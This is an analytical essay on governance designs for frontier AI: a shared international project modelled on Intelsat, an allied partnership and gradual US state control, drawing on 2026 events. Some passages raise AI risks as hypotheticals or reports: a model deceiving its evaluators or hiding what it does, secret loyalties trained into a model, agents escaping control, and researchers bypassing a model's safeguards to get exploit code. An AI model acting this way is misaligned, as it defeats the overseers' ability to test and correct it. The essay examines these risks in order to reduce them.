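Intelsat owned and managed the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements that based votes on telephone use. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5 percent under those agreements. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. Private contractors built the satellites, and the network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent, and the members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

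MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would give an AGI project a similar structure. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes.

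The project would hire one or more existing labs to do the work. Member countries would allow other training runs above 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved them and could check that the resulting AI wouldn't meaningfully automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so private labs could do much larger training runs on their own.

Nonmembers in good standing would receive part of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. China could join and buy shares but couldn't be a founder. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

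Each founder would hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the proposal with detailed notes, suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this. The method sets a key as the value at zero of a random degree-five polynomial and gives each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so recover the key, but five reveal nothing about it. Somebody normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so this protects a stored copy much better than one in use.

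### Who could start or stop a training run?

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Starting or pausing a training run takes only a simple majority, so the United States could start a run that might produce an AI able to do AI research, even if every other member voted against it. "Major decisions" need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the lab, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

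If tests halfway through the project suggested that the model was deceiving its evaluators, the other founders could not force a pause over the United States' objection, even if they all wanted one. Together they have 15 percent of the votes, and they would lose 48 to 52 even if every share not held by the United States carried a vote and supported them. The United States could pause the project without anyone's agreement.

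The allies would have more influence beforehand. The treaty requires a responsible scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for going further, and two-thirds of the votes must approve it. The allies could insist that the policy include a rule to stop training if a model fails such a test. But enforcing the project's agreements is also a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. If Washington denied that the model had failed, its 52 percent would be enough to block enforcement.

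Only the United States could legally block a training run or a pause by itself, but other founding members might be able to stop a run physically. Forethought's proposal, though not its draft treaty, would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centers. If each leader could use them alone, New Zealand could stop a run even without the votes to block it.

The rules for major decisions also have gaps. To release a model's weights, the United States would need another 14⅔ percent of the votes. If China had bought the whole 23 percent on offer, the two countries could release the weights even if every other founder objected. Forethought's summary includes a rule that would prevent this, requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree as well, but the treaty text omits it. If companies had bought the 23 percent instead, and only the remaining shares counted,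 the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone.

Better drafting could fix these gaps, and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but American control of training is deliberate. Forethought argues that giving other countries a say in only a few decisions would achieve most of the benefits of international control, while making the project less bureaucratic and more acceptable to Washington. That seems reasonable for preventing a dictatorship, since allies could help ensure that the AI isn't loyal to one president. It does much less to prevent a loss of control, because the US would still decide whether to continue a dangerous training run, which may be the most important decision of all.

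### The allied partnership

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), first posted publicly in July 2025, describes a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. The Future of Life Institute's page for the grant behind this work, *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), had called the project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks that comparison is misleading, because CERN does science with few military uses and includes geopolitical rivals. He prefers a comparison to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and got access according to what they paid. He also notes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

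The members would be the United States, democratic allies in Europe and East Asia, Canada, Australia, and companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. The allies would probably have no votes. The American government would consult them before deciding, and they could object or leave. Belfield thinks consensus or majority voting would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted by its partners.

The partnership would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance, building one cluster and training one model, and would expand if this went well. It wouldn't ban private training. Chipmakers would sell the partnership their newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and companies could buy them once it had moved on to the next generation. Labs could join as partners and make a profit, or build smaller models themselves. Users in member countries would use the finished model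 remotely or through licensed organizations that held copies of the weights.

Two other institutions would support the partnership. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and inspect large data centers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of advanced chips only to countries that met those standards, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear material. China would be outside the partnership and probably outside the agency at first, but the chip agreement would give it a way to regain access to chips.

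| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs | Nine founders, later joined by other countries and large companies | The United States, democratic allies and leading companies |
| Votes | Not specified | US 52%, other founders 15% together | Probably none for allies |
| Private labs | Narrow AI, and training below 10²⁴ operations | Contracts, nonvoting shares, and training below 10²⁷ operations | Partnership work, or smaller models on older chips |
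| Model weights | Kept at a secure, isolated site | Split among the founders | Kept at a US site, perhaps with licensed copies abroad |
| Benefits | Shared equitably among members | Profits for investors and for countries in good standing | Access for members, with the United States first |
| China | Possible co-leader | Can join, but not as a founder | Excluded |

Belfield judges an allied project better than a private or national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. His ranking for misuse looks generous, because the allies have no vote. He argues that Washington would have to explain its plans to partners who could withdraw. The option to withdraw gives allies real influence while Washington still needs their money and chips, but if one left after the project had built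 AGI, the United States would still have the AGI.

### Would Washington accept limits on its own lead?

Intelsat is the best evidence that the United States might agree to a joint project. It could have built the satellites alone, and it committed itself to an international system before its allies put much pressure on it. But it did so largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have defeated the purpose. The US military also kept separate satellites for its own use, and that separation would be hard to copy with AGI because the same system could design both weapons and medicines.

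In 1964, the United States got early control of Intelsat by agreeing to give up influence later. Forethought thinks a similar bargain might work for AGI, and its draft treaty requires permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But a lot could change in five years of an intelligence explosion. If the early years determine who holds power, a promise to renegotiate afterward is worth much less to the allies than it was with Intelsat.

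On the other hand, allies have more to bargain with this time. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and allies could offer money, researchers and a secure chip supply. Forethought also lists threats they could make, such as selling to China instead or even attacking American data centers. It concedes that many of these look far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they expected an intelligence explosion soon. However, it thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which also makes a joint project less likely. Belfield adds that East Asian allies can't easily defy a country that protects them from China.

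The kill switches would be especially hard to agree on. In the notes to Forethought's proposal, MacAskill says the United States plausibly wouldn't accept them, and suggests that each founding country own a share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If the United States owned half of them, its partners could slow the project down but not stop it. A president who has promised to keep America's lead might agree to that, especially if other countries were helping to pay.

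### Would an alliance without China only enlarge the race?

Belfield thinks China would find an allied project less threatening than a national one, because it would be hard to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack and keep it secret. Members would also have to tell each other about training runs, and could pass some of that information to Beijing. But he also expects the allies to give the project a clear lead, which a rival would fear.

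Suppose China gives an American national project a 60 percent chance of reaching superintelligence first, and an 80 percent chance of subordinating China if it does. The overall risk to China is then 48 percent. If allies join the project and raise its chance of getting there first to 80 percent, but lower the chance that it would then subordinate China to 60 percent, the risk is still 48 percent. The allies would have to restrain Washington considerably just to offset the strength they added.

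Forethought's version might also speed up the race, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill would accept getting AGI sooner if its developers had a big enough lead to stop and start when they needed to. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument for using a lead to work on safety, but in MacAskill's version more countries would contribute to the lead. Both arguments are weaker if Chinese labs stay only months behind.

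Forethought's proposal offers China more than the 2024 version of the entente strategy did. A member country could buy frontier chips, which American export controls now restrict, and China could get many other benefits just by staying out of frontier training. But the project would decide by a two-thirds vote whether China was in good standing, and Chinese leaders would have to trust their rivals to keep honoring the bargain after gaining superintelligence.

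MAGIC avoids this problem by letting China help lead. It would be the best of the three designs for ending the race, but it would require the same kind of agreement between Washington and Beijing as a halt. The two governments would also have to work together inside the project, while under a halt they would only need to monitor each other.

### Would more members mean more spies?

Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen. Belfield says Fuchs's case is a worry in any discussion of sharing AI with allies, but he points out that several other atomic spies were Americans. He would keep the main site in the United States under American security rules, including intensive vetting and limits on foreign travel, though he expects these rules to hurt recruitment and slow research.

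Sending weights to licensed organizations abroad would undo some of that protection. If each site had an independent 3 percent chance of theft each year, ten sites would have a 26 percent chance of at least one theft a year. Remote access is safer because the weights can stay in one place. Intelsat's members shared all their technical information, but a reply to a commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that an AGI project could share only some of its own. It also argues that countries inside a joint project would have less reason to build their own frontier AI and perhaps release it to everyone. Security is therefore a good reason to keep the membership small and give members remote access, but not a decisive reason to exclude allies altogether.

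### A "CERN for AI" without the superpowers

If Washington refuses to share control, its allies could try to build frontier AI together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose this for "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI resources. (This is Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum, not MIRI's David Abecassis.) The group fears that without a joint project, these countries will have to depend on foreign AI or go without it and fall behind. The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

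The costs look just about manageable for a group of countries. The blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, while the EU has committed over €20 billion to AI infrastructure. Staying at the frontier would cost much more, because developers have to keep doing research and buying new chips. The group hopes to save money by using better methods and focusing on reliability.

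European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to pool Europe's AI resources in a similar way to CERN. CFG's *CERN for AI* presents this pledge as an answer to Europe's weak competitiveness. Others use the name for quite different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, proposes merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Chatham House suggests that a CERN for AI could arrange for researchers to test the most advanced models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He also said he thought he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one.

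*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a joint project would realistically be a new lab trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. It says a merger of all the leading companies under a pause would help but is unlikely. It recommends binding red lines first, then an inspection agency. This is a fair criticism of the bridge-power plan as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, since another competitor near the frontier could make the race worse. The plan might still help indirectly, because countries that could credibly build their own AI would have a better chance of getting a say in an American project.

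### Why Forethought has moved on

MacAskill still tentatively preferred an international project to the other feasible options when Forethought published the proposal in January 2026. His main reservations were that such an arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy could lead to worse decisions, and that a monopoly would concentrate power more than well-regulated private labs would. The last point resembles Hadshar and Davidson's objection to any single Western project. MacAskill also acknowledged that the founding members would not represent most of humanity.

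In a note to Forethought's proposal, he says he has become more hesitant since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because competing labs would be less dangerous and the winner less powerful. He doesn't currently plan to pursue the research further, but he thinks detailed designs are worth having in case an event suddenly makes governments want a joint project.

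## Is gradual state control a workable middle course?

Gradual state control takes many small political decisions, whereas a national project, a halt or a joint project would each take one very large one. The United States made several of these small decisions in 2026. *Soft Nationalization*, an August 2024 analysis by Cheng and colleagues, predicted that the US government would take this approach to frontier AI. Companies would keep their owners, but the government would add new powers over the companies whenever it saw a threat to national security.

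### The levers

Cheng and colleagues listed thirteen sets of policy levers, many with precedents in other industries. The sets differ mainly in what the state would control.

| What the state controls | Example | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Government staff work permanently inside each lab | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Security | Key researchers need security clearances | Defense contractors |
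| Use | Labs may not sell to certain foreign customers | The Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations |
| Release | Labs need approval before deploying a model for certain purposes | Federal approval of new drugs |
| Ownership | The state buys a majority of the voting shares | General Motors in 2009 |

Each set ranges from mild to harsh. The government could ask a lab to report its large training runs, require permission for them, or ban them. It could buy a 10 percent stake, take a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, or buy the whole company.

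The analysis includes scenarios in which officials combine the levers. In one, American intelligence learns in late 2029 that China can coordinate swarms of combat drones without human help. The government responds by requiring clearances for key researchers, putting its representatives on the labs' boards, restricting what researchers may share abroad, and requiring permits for the newest chips. The labs keep their private shareholders but lose much of their freedom. The government buys a company outright only in the harshest scenario, set in 2035, and that company is a biotech startup whose AI can design viruses.

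Cheng and colleagues wanted to give safety researchers a realistic picture of what Washington would do, and did not recommend any of it. They thought a full takeover would be a last resort, partly because policymakers would worry about losing the competition that had given America its lead. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would also be hard to take over, since each was worth more than $1 trillion and was building frontier models into the rest of its business. And the government could get most of what it wanted, such as keeping models away from China, without buying the companies.

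One reader objected that these reasons treat AI like a normal technology, and that a government seriously frightened of superintelligence would find the money and change the law. The reply was that owning AI differs from controlling it. Officials might also need three to five years to become as worried as safety researchers, and they would try the milder measures in the meantime. The prediction is therefore more convincing for the years before officials expect superintelligence than for the years after.

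Another reader complained that the term covers too much, since governments inspect and buy from most industries without anyone calling it nationalization. Cheng and colleagues agreed that the term fits the milder levers badly. The name matters because someone who would accept inspections might oppose them if they were called nationalization.

### Could officials just ask?

The government might not need formal powers at first. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab. They explain that their bosses only want to follow the lab's progress, and that nobody wants the fuss of involving Congress. Laws on exporting military technology are broad enough that a lab would be foolish to refuse, so officials could go from friendly monitoring to steering the lab's work as AGI came closer.

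The essay disclaims expertise in government or law, and its legal analysis relies partly on chatbots. But events in 2026 supported its main idea. The government used export law against one lab, and another developer limited a launch at officials' request.

The essay leaves open whether such control would be good. Fewer AGI projects would mean fewer chances for an accident or deliberate misuse, but control could also put AGI in the hands of dangerous leaders and make the race with other countries more hostile. Informal control also leaves little for a court or Congress to review, because nobody else learns what danger led an official to talk a lab out of a release, or whether an official asked the lab for a political favor instead.

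### What Washington did in 2026

At the start of the year, the Department of War and Anthropic clashed over the company's two red lines, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Contracts are among the mildest levers on the 2024 list, but the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the supply chain designation showed how much pressure a government can put on a company it buys from.

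The department had other suppliers in any case. In May it announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

In the same month, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, coordinates these tests.

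President Trump made the government's early access to models more formal with an executive order on June 2. Lennett (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. The main argument seems to have been about how long the government would have access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final order allows 30.

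Those 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", so they don't necessarily end with a public release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are covered. Developers can then give the government access and work with it to choose the partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. By September the government had a framework for carrying out the order but was keeping it confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

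On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the government's action the most significant American step so far to restrict advanced models.

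Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The company benefits from that conclusion. But outsiders had little basis for challenging it, because the government hadn't published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

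The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, partly on the grounds that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Such a case can easily last longer than the order it challenges, and this directive was in force for only 18 days.

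The department relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for certain partners on June 26 and lifted the rest on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

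Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*. In an order four weeks earlier, the president had disclaimed any intention to require approval. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode.

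Mayer Brown also describes a case in which the government issued no directive. On the day the government relaxed the Mythos controls, another developer announced that it was releasing new models only to a small group of partners at first, because the government had asked it to. The developer called this a short-term step. The arrangement is close to the scenario imagined in the essay on informal control.

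Government ownership has also come up, but it has led to little so far. President Trump had shown interest in public stakes, and in early June the R Street Institute cited reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned nationalization. The companies' later commitments to the White House cover safety controls, audits and board oversight, but give the government no shares.

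Those commitments began with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

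The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies met the president's AI task force. They agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls must be in place by January 31, 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls should monitor models' alignment and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Both measures deal with loss of control more directly than the June order's tests of hacking ability.

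But the deadline is for hiring an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that ignored a bad audit would embarrass itself, but it could leave the accord without breaking any law.

These events fit the 2024 prediction fairly well. Washington used several forms of control without taking over any company. But its control fluctuated, rising sharply in June when officials were alarmed about one model, dropping back within three weeks, and returning in the fall as a set of promises.

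### What the labs ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both say voluntary arrangements are not enough, and each proposed a federal law in June. They disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would eventually require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and independent auditors would check once a year whether large developers were following the safety rules.

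Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would go further. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. For dangerous models, the framework gives lawmakers options including fines, a ban on further deployments until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

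| | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | CAISI before release, plus outside assessors | The developer, with regular outside reviews |
| Power to block | None | Several options for lawmakers to choose from |
| A required evaluation is missing | The developer may release if CAISI is late | The agency could seek penalties |
| State laws on frontier safety | A federal law would replace them | They stay unless the federal law is at least as strict as the framework's toughest measures |

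In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that takes its title from the blueprint, Khan (2026) argues that OpenAI's requirement would be effective only for as many models as CAISI could evaluate on time. If five labs each submitted six models a year and CAISI could finish only 20 evaluations on time, ten of the 30 models could reach the public without a completed evaluation. A lab with something to hide could also submit its model when CAISI was busiest. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. If Congress overrode state laws before those methods existed, there could be a period with no working rules. She suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

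OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting carefully. A new office with few staff and immature tests would make mistakes if it had to approve every model, and the blueprint would let the office take on new responsibilities as it gained experience. But a developer that expects to win a race by releasing a model should not make the final decision on whether that model is safe.

One optional safeguard in Anthropic's version would weaken it by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant danger, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was biased or lacked sufficient access. But if a qualified evaluator with enough time and access agreed with the developer that a model was safe, the agency would have to accept that conclusion, even if its own experts disagreed. The safeguard would prevent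 political interference, but it would also stop officials from acting on classified evidence that the evaluator hadn't seen.

Anthropic's rules are also fairly narrow in scope. They would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Anthropic's threshold. However, Anthropic's framework says the government may need to lower the threshold as methods improve.

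Anthropic published the framework two days before the Fable directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Its objection to the June directive is consistent with its support for regulation, because the directive came with none of the framework's protections. Under the framework, the agency would have had to show a specific violation and treat equally capable models alike, and the company could have challenged the decision in an expedited review.

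### Does it leave the race intact?

People who fear loss of control can object that none of these measures slows AI development. The June order gives officials time to look at a finished model, and the accord asks companies to watch their models more carefully, but a lab can comply with both and keep training the next model as fast as it can. Cheng and colleagues expected that the US government would not choose to slow frontier AI without an international agreement that included China.

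Voluntary delays can put careful labs at a disadvantage. A lab that is 60 days ahead of its closest competitor loses half its lead if it waits 30 days for government testing and the competitor doesn't. If both have to wait, the lead stays at 60 days. This is a strong argument for making pre-release testing mandatory, but it applies only to labs under the same government, and it is weaker if a lab can do its other release preparations during the 30 days.

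A more serious gap is that most of the rules apply at release. An intelligence explosion would start inside a lab, with a model that the company might not intend to sell. Under OpenAI's blueprint, outside assessors would regularly examine both powerful models used internally and progress toward self-improving AI. Anthropic's risk reports would cover internal models substantially riskier than the public ones. So officials would probably hear about the danger, but neither proposal would let them stop a training run.

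Supporters of the middle course can answer that information has to come first. A government that can't measure how fast AI research is speeding up has no basis for limiting it, and politicians won't vote for a pause over a danger nobody has shown them. OpenAI wants CAISI's findings to inform decisions about the pace of development, which it says no single company should make. Rules could also become much stricter without nationalization. For example, Kokotajlo wants a limit on research computing, which would slow every lab.

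That answer depends on having enough time. Amodei warned in September that AI agents may escape control within six months, or by mid-March 2027. That is about six weeks after the deadline for minimum internal standards, when the auditors may still be working on their first reports.

### Is it nationalization in installments?

Adam Thierer rejects government equity stakes as well as outright state ownership because he thinks both rest on the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Officials whose government owned part of an AI company would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were acceptable. In a competitive market, these questions are settled through many companies trying and most of them failing.

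Thierer uses "soft" nationalization to mean only equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships, a narrower meaning than in *Soft Nationalization*. He accepts taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, so he doesn't have to oppose every safety test. His argument is strongest against special deals between the government and particular companies. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed an OpenAI model and would have a reason to be harder on OpenAI's competitors. These incentives should worry people who want strict safety rules as much as they worry Thierer.

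The Fable episode was also a special deal in this sense, although no shares changed hands. The government singled out one company, negotiated for two weeks, and lifted the restriction after the company added safeguards. The next lab in this position can't infer a rule from the outcome, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department. By Thierer's standard, a general law that let the government block dangerous models could be less objectionable than the informal control the United States has now, even though the law would look like a bigger step toward state control.

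His case is harder to make against general rules strict enough to prevent catastrophe. A small agency enforcing such rules would still be making political decisions about which models the public could use. Government powers also tend to accumulate. Once the government has staff in the labs, clearances for the researchers and a veto over releases, owning the labs adds little except the profits. No single step would have looked like nationalization, so Congress might never vote on it.

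On the other hand, small steps are easier to reverse. Anthropic's customers regained access to Fable 5 within three weeks. If the government had merged the labs in June because of the same Amazon report, it could not have undone the merger by July. Gradual control would also leave several private labs, which could expose each other's mistakes or take the government to court.

### Who is responsible if a model goes wrong?

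Suppose a lab gives the government early access to a model under the June order. Officials test it for 30 days and find that it sometimes hides what it is doing. They mention this to the lab but raise no objection, because their main job was to test the model's hacking ability, which looks acceptable. The lab releases the model, and it later causes a disaster. The lab points out that the government tested the model, and the officials correctly answer that the program was voluntary and the decision was the lab's.

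Officials already have considerable leverage under this arrangement. They see models early, help choose who gets them first, and can threaten a lab with export controls or the loss of contracts. But no agency has a duty to decide whether a model is safe, and the June order doesn't require anyone to publish a reason for allowing its release. Jonah Sinick found the same weakness in the 2008 financial crisis.

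Under OpenAI's blueprint, responsibility would at least be clear, since the developer would make the final decision and face liability for severe harm. Khan points out that the blueprint states this liability only as a principle, and that the rest of the system depends on turning it into a workable standard. Even a good standard would do little about the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and a lawsuit would be useless after human extinction. Those risks require someone with the authority to refuse permission beforehand.

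An agency with that power might become too cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but would rarely notice the medical discoveries it had delayed. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent may think the extra caution is worthwhile, but Thierer would not. But the officials who turned off Fable 5 could block a model without any of the usual obligations to publish their evidence, apply the same test to other labs, or explain what had changed when they allowed it.

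Lawmakers could fix much of this without nationalizing anything. They could name one agency, require it to approve or reject the most capable models by a deadline, make it publish its reasons with any secrets removed, and let companies appeal. They would also have to cover models that a lab uses only for its own research. The White House's interest in making the accord binding gives them an opportunity. But a law that only copied the accord would require companies to hire auditors without specifying who must act on the auditors' findings.

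## Can a government be trusted with the only project?

If a national project built a dangerous model, the government would clearly be responsible. But it would be hard for anyone to stop the government from training that model, or from using an obedient one against its own citizens. Supporters and opponents of a single project both fear that a few people could end up controlling superintelligence. They disagree about whether a long-established government or a group of competing companies offers better protection against that.

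### The records of states and companies

Aschenbrenner calls his case for a government chain of command "simply a Burkean argument", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred institutions that had survived to new ones that seemed good in theory. He trusts the labs' own governance structures less than the courts and military norms that restrain the government. He adds that Americans don't give private companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.

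The labs' record has worsened since he wrote that in 2024. Schneier and Sanders point out on Schneier on Security that OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, feared uncontrolled corporate AI, and that market incentives then co-opted both companies. In early 2026, Anthropic removed a core safety commitment around the time it was fighting the Pentagon over its two red lines. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covers both stories.

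Government rules haven't lasted well either. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the repeal discarded tools designed to reveal the kinds of risk that alarmed the administration a year later.

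Aschenbrenner compares old institutions with startups, but a national project would also be a new institution. Even *America's Superintelligence Project*, which treats the race with China as underway, concedes that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". Some of them are also slow, such as congressional elections, which come every two years, while Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion in which the situation changes every week.

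Courts can move faster. After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company sued, and a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction and called the government's move "Orwellian" (*How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Will End*). The government appealed. The injunction is decent evidence for Aschenbrenner, since an old institution restrained the executive branch in a dispute about a new technology. But the judge could act only because a separate company had the money, lawyers and a reason to sue. In a national project, the same dispute would have been between officials and their own staff, and it would probably have been classified.

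### What disappears when the labs merge

In a December 2024 analysis for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider what would change if one Western project replaced several. The most obvious loss would be competing labs, which have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. This matters especially for secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to appear neutral while serving one person or group. Hadshar and Davidson think such a loyalty would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project, because fewer independent experts could discover it.

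People outside the project would also have less access to advanced AI. Competing labs have to sell their good models soon, cheaply and to many customers, or their competitors will. A single project could keep its best models for itself. One reader doubted this, arguing that competition leaves labs little profit from selling access, while a monopolist could make a lot. Hadshar replied that the monopolist could sell weaker models at a big markup and use the strongest ones to entrench itself. The US government has already restricted access without owning a lab. When it relaxed its June 2026 controls on Mythos 5, it first let Anthropic supply the model to over 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, Fortune (2026) reported.

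Finally, a single project would be harder to tell apart from the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect the government to work closely with AI developers however many there are, but a president can't follow five labs as closely as one. A single project would also get more of the government's other resources and lose more of its independence. They think all this would make a coup, and then a permanent dictatorship, more likely, and would leave fewer people able to influence what kind of future AI brings about.

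Good design could reduce these dangers. Besides sharing its models with private companies, the project could publish its risk analyses. Congress could ban it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson think such rules are less robust than competition. The project would suffer for breaking a rule only if somebody enforced it, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses customers automatically.

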